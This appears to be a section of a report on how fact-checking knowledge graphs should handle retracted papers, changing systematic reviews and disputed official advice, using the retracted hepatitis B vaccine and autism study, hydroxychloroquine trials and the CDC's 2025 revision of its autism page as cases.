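### Following a retraction through the graph

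Gallagher and Goodman's *Hepatitis B vaccination of male neonates and autism diagnosis, NHIS 1997-2002* (2010) reported that boys who received the vaccine in their first month of life had three times the odds of an autism diagnosis. The *Journal of Toxicology and Environmental Health* retracted it on 21 May 2026. According to *Study linking autism and vaccines retracted* (Becker's Behavioral Health), the journal cited an independent statistical review, the very small number of autism cases (31) and a conclusion that wrongly suggested causation. Neither author agreed. Goodman told Retraction Watch that they had never meant the paper to be the final word and had called for larger studies (*Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism*, 2026).

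To handle retractions, a knowledge graph needs a list of supporting papers for every triple. When a journal retracts a paper, a program can remove it from all the lists and withdraw any triple whose list is now empty. The program should not add the opposite triple. For example, retracting a paper that linked a vaccine to a higher risk of autism removes a reason to think the vaccine raises that risk, but evidence that it doesn't has to come from other studies.

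Papers that cite the retracted one are harder to handle. Retraction Watch counts 50 citations, four of them in papers by Mark and David Geier, a father and son known for promoting discredited claims about vaccines and autism. If those four papers repeat the finding, an extraction program could produce the same triple from each. The triple would then appear to have five supporting papers when it has only one source of data, and four of those papers would still support it after the retraction. A filter that keeps only repeated triples, like the one in *SemaTyP*, would be more likely to keep this one because of the repetition.

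A sensible program would flag the papers that cite the study and let a person decide which to withdraw, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them. A 2014 review for the US government, for example, included the study and still found too little evidence of a link. To find the citing papers, a graph needs good records of its sources, like those in the rare-disease graph that researchers tested with planted errors.

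Retractions also come late. This one took 16 years, and *The Lancet* took 12 to retract the 1998 article on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Journals sometimes publish a warning first. In *3 of RFK Jr.’s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized*, Walker (2026) describes a 2020 paper on the health of vaccinated children that now carries an "expression of concern" while the publisher investigates. A graph could give such papers a status between valid and retracted, so a checker could still show them but not base a verdict on them alone.

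A search index that keeps its own copies of abstracts has a similar problem, because a copy from before May 2026 doesn't include the retraction notice. Official websites can also be out of date. In September 2026, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page still described the study's threefold risk without mentioning the retraction.

### Living reviews and automatic updates

Someone has to decide when new evidence is strong enough to change a stored fact. In a living systematic review, a team of experts keeps searching for new studies and revises the review's conclusion as they appear, instead of starting again after several years. This suits a knowledge graph well, because its maintainers can store the review's current conclusion with its date and replace both when the next version comes out, without having to weigh the individual papers.

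The main limitation is that the work is slow and needs experts. Of the 13,657 questions in MedRevQA, 12,122 have only one review. We know that the verdict changed for 512 questions, which is about 4% of the total but 33% of those that Cochrane reviewed again. We can't infer from either figure what share of the single reviews have outdated verdicts, because reviewers probably return first to questions with new evidence.

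Programs can extract triples from new papers much faster than experts can review them. The hydroxychloroquine case shows why this is risky. In its memorandum, the FDA summarised eight publications since March on whether the drugs help patients clear the virus:

| Result with hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine | Publications | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| Faster clearance | 2 | Both observational |
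| No clear difference | 5 | Two randomised, three observational |
| Slower clearance | 1 | Observational |

The sorting is approximate, since some of the studies compared the drugs with other antivirals. A system that filters for repeated triples would have kept the claim that the drugs speed up clearance, because two papers reported it. Both were preprints that had not been peer reviewed, and neither had assigned patients to treatments at random. The FDA gave the most weight to the randomised trial with 150 patients, which found no difference. A program could copy this reasoning if it stored the type and size of each study.

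As a compromise, the program could search for new papers and mark the affected triples as "under review" until an expert has looked at them. In April 2020, a checker with this rule would have shown readers that researchers were still studying hydroxychloroquine, which was the best answer available at the time.

### When authorities disagree

Official advice can change without any new evidence. Until 19 November 2025, the CDC stated on its vaccines and autism page that studies had found "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" (quoted in HealthDay's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*, 2025). That day, it replaced the text and called its old position "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research has not ruled out infant vaccines as a possible cause of autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic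 of vaccines, ordered the change himself, and nobody consulted the CDC's own group on developmental disabilities, according to the health magazine POZ.

The CDC gives several reasons on the page:

- A US law, the Data Quality Act, requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish.
- Reviews in 1991, 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.
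- No study shows that any of the seven vaccines recommended in the first year of life do not cause autism.
- Reviews did find strong evidence of no association for the MMR vaccine, but the studies behind them were observational and had flaws.
- Autism diagnoses have risen along with the number of vaccines that infants receive.

Medical organisations and autism researchers rejected the change. FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* objects that many rigorous studies have looked for a link and found none. In *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups*, the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Physicians and others called on the CDC to return to evidence-based information. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports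 that the new page falsely presents the question as open.

The critics have a much stronger case. No study can rule out arbitrarily small effects. If a study of a million children found the same autism rate with and without a vaccine, with a margin of error of 5% either way, it would rule out a 10% increase in risk but not a 1% increase. Under the CDC's new standard, a knowledge graph could contain hardly any negative relations, not even (ginger, does not cure, cancer). The rise in autism diagnoses is also weak evidence of a link to vaccines, because many other things rose over the same period, including doctors' readiness to diagnose autism.

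The CDC also cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which found no increased risk of developmental disorders. It then points to two results in the study's supplementary material, which show higher rates of some developmental conditions with moderate aluminium exposure and a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. When researchers compare many groups and outcomes, some differences will appear by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one result being "significant" at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

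The CDC does have a point about detail. The evidence on MMR is much stronger than the evidence on some other vaccines, and a graph with a single node for "vaccines" can't represent the difference. Storing a separate fact for each vaccine would be better. Where reviewers found too little evidence, the graph should record the lack of evidence, which is not a reason to suspect a link.

A fact-checking program needs a rule for such disagreements, and different rules lead to different verdicts on the claim that vaccines do not cause autism:

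| Rule | Before 19 November 2025 | After 19 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the CDC's latest statement | Supported | Unsupported |
| Count the medical organisations on each side | Supported | Supported |
| Follow the systematic reviews | Strong support for MMR, too little evidence for some other vaccines | No change |

The last rule seems best. A checker that always followed the CDC would have reversed its verdict overnight, although no new study had appeared. In August 2026, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link. Counting organisations gives a reasonable answer here, but many of them rely on the same studies, so their judgements are not fully independent.

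Some programs try to estimate how reliable each source is from how often other sources agree with it. At the start of November 2025, such a program would have given the CDC an excellent score, based on statements that different people had made over decades. It would therefore have given the agency's new statement far too much weight, at least until the score fell. These programs should record dates for reliability scores as well as for statements.

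The graph should still record what each agency claims, with dates, but as a fact about the agency, separate from the medical fact. A checker could then confirm a headline that the CDC no longer denies a link, and also show readers that the evidence has not changed. The graph should also store a copy of the page, because the CDC rewrote it at the same web address. A triple extracted from the earlier version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), would now cite a page that contradicts it.

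The new page can also mislead extraction programs because it still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism*", with an asterisk, directly above the text that disputes this. A program that gives headings extra weight would store the opposite of the agency's position. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the CDC changed the page again in July 2026 but kept its main claim.

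Even the dates of official advice can be disputed. In January 2026, the CDC cut back its schedule of childhood vaccines. In March, a federal court suspended the change, and the government appealed, according to Techdirt, a technology news site. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that President Trump later signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children. A graph that had given the old schedule an end date in January would have had to remove that date in March. For advice like this, a checker should probably list who recommends what and since when, instead of giving a one-word verdict.
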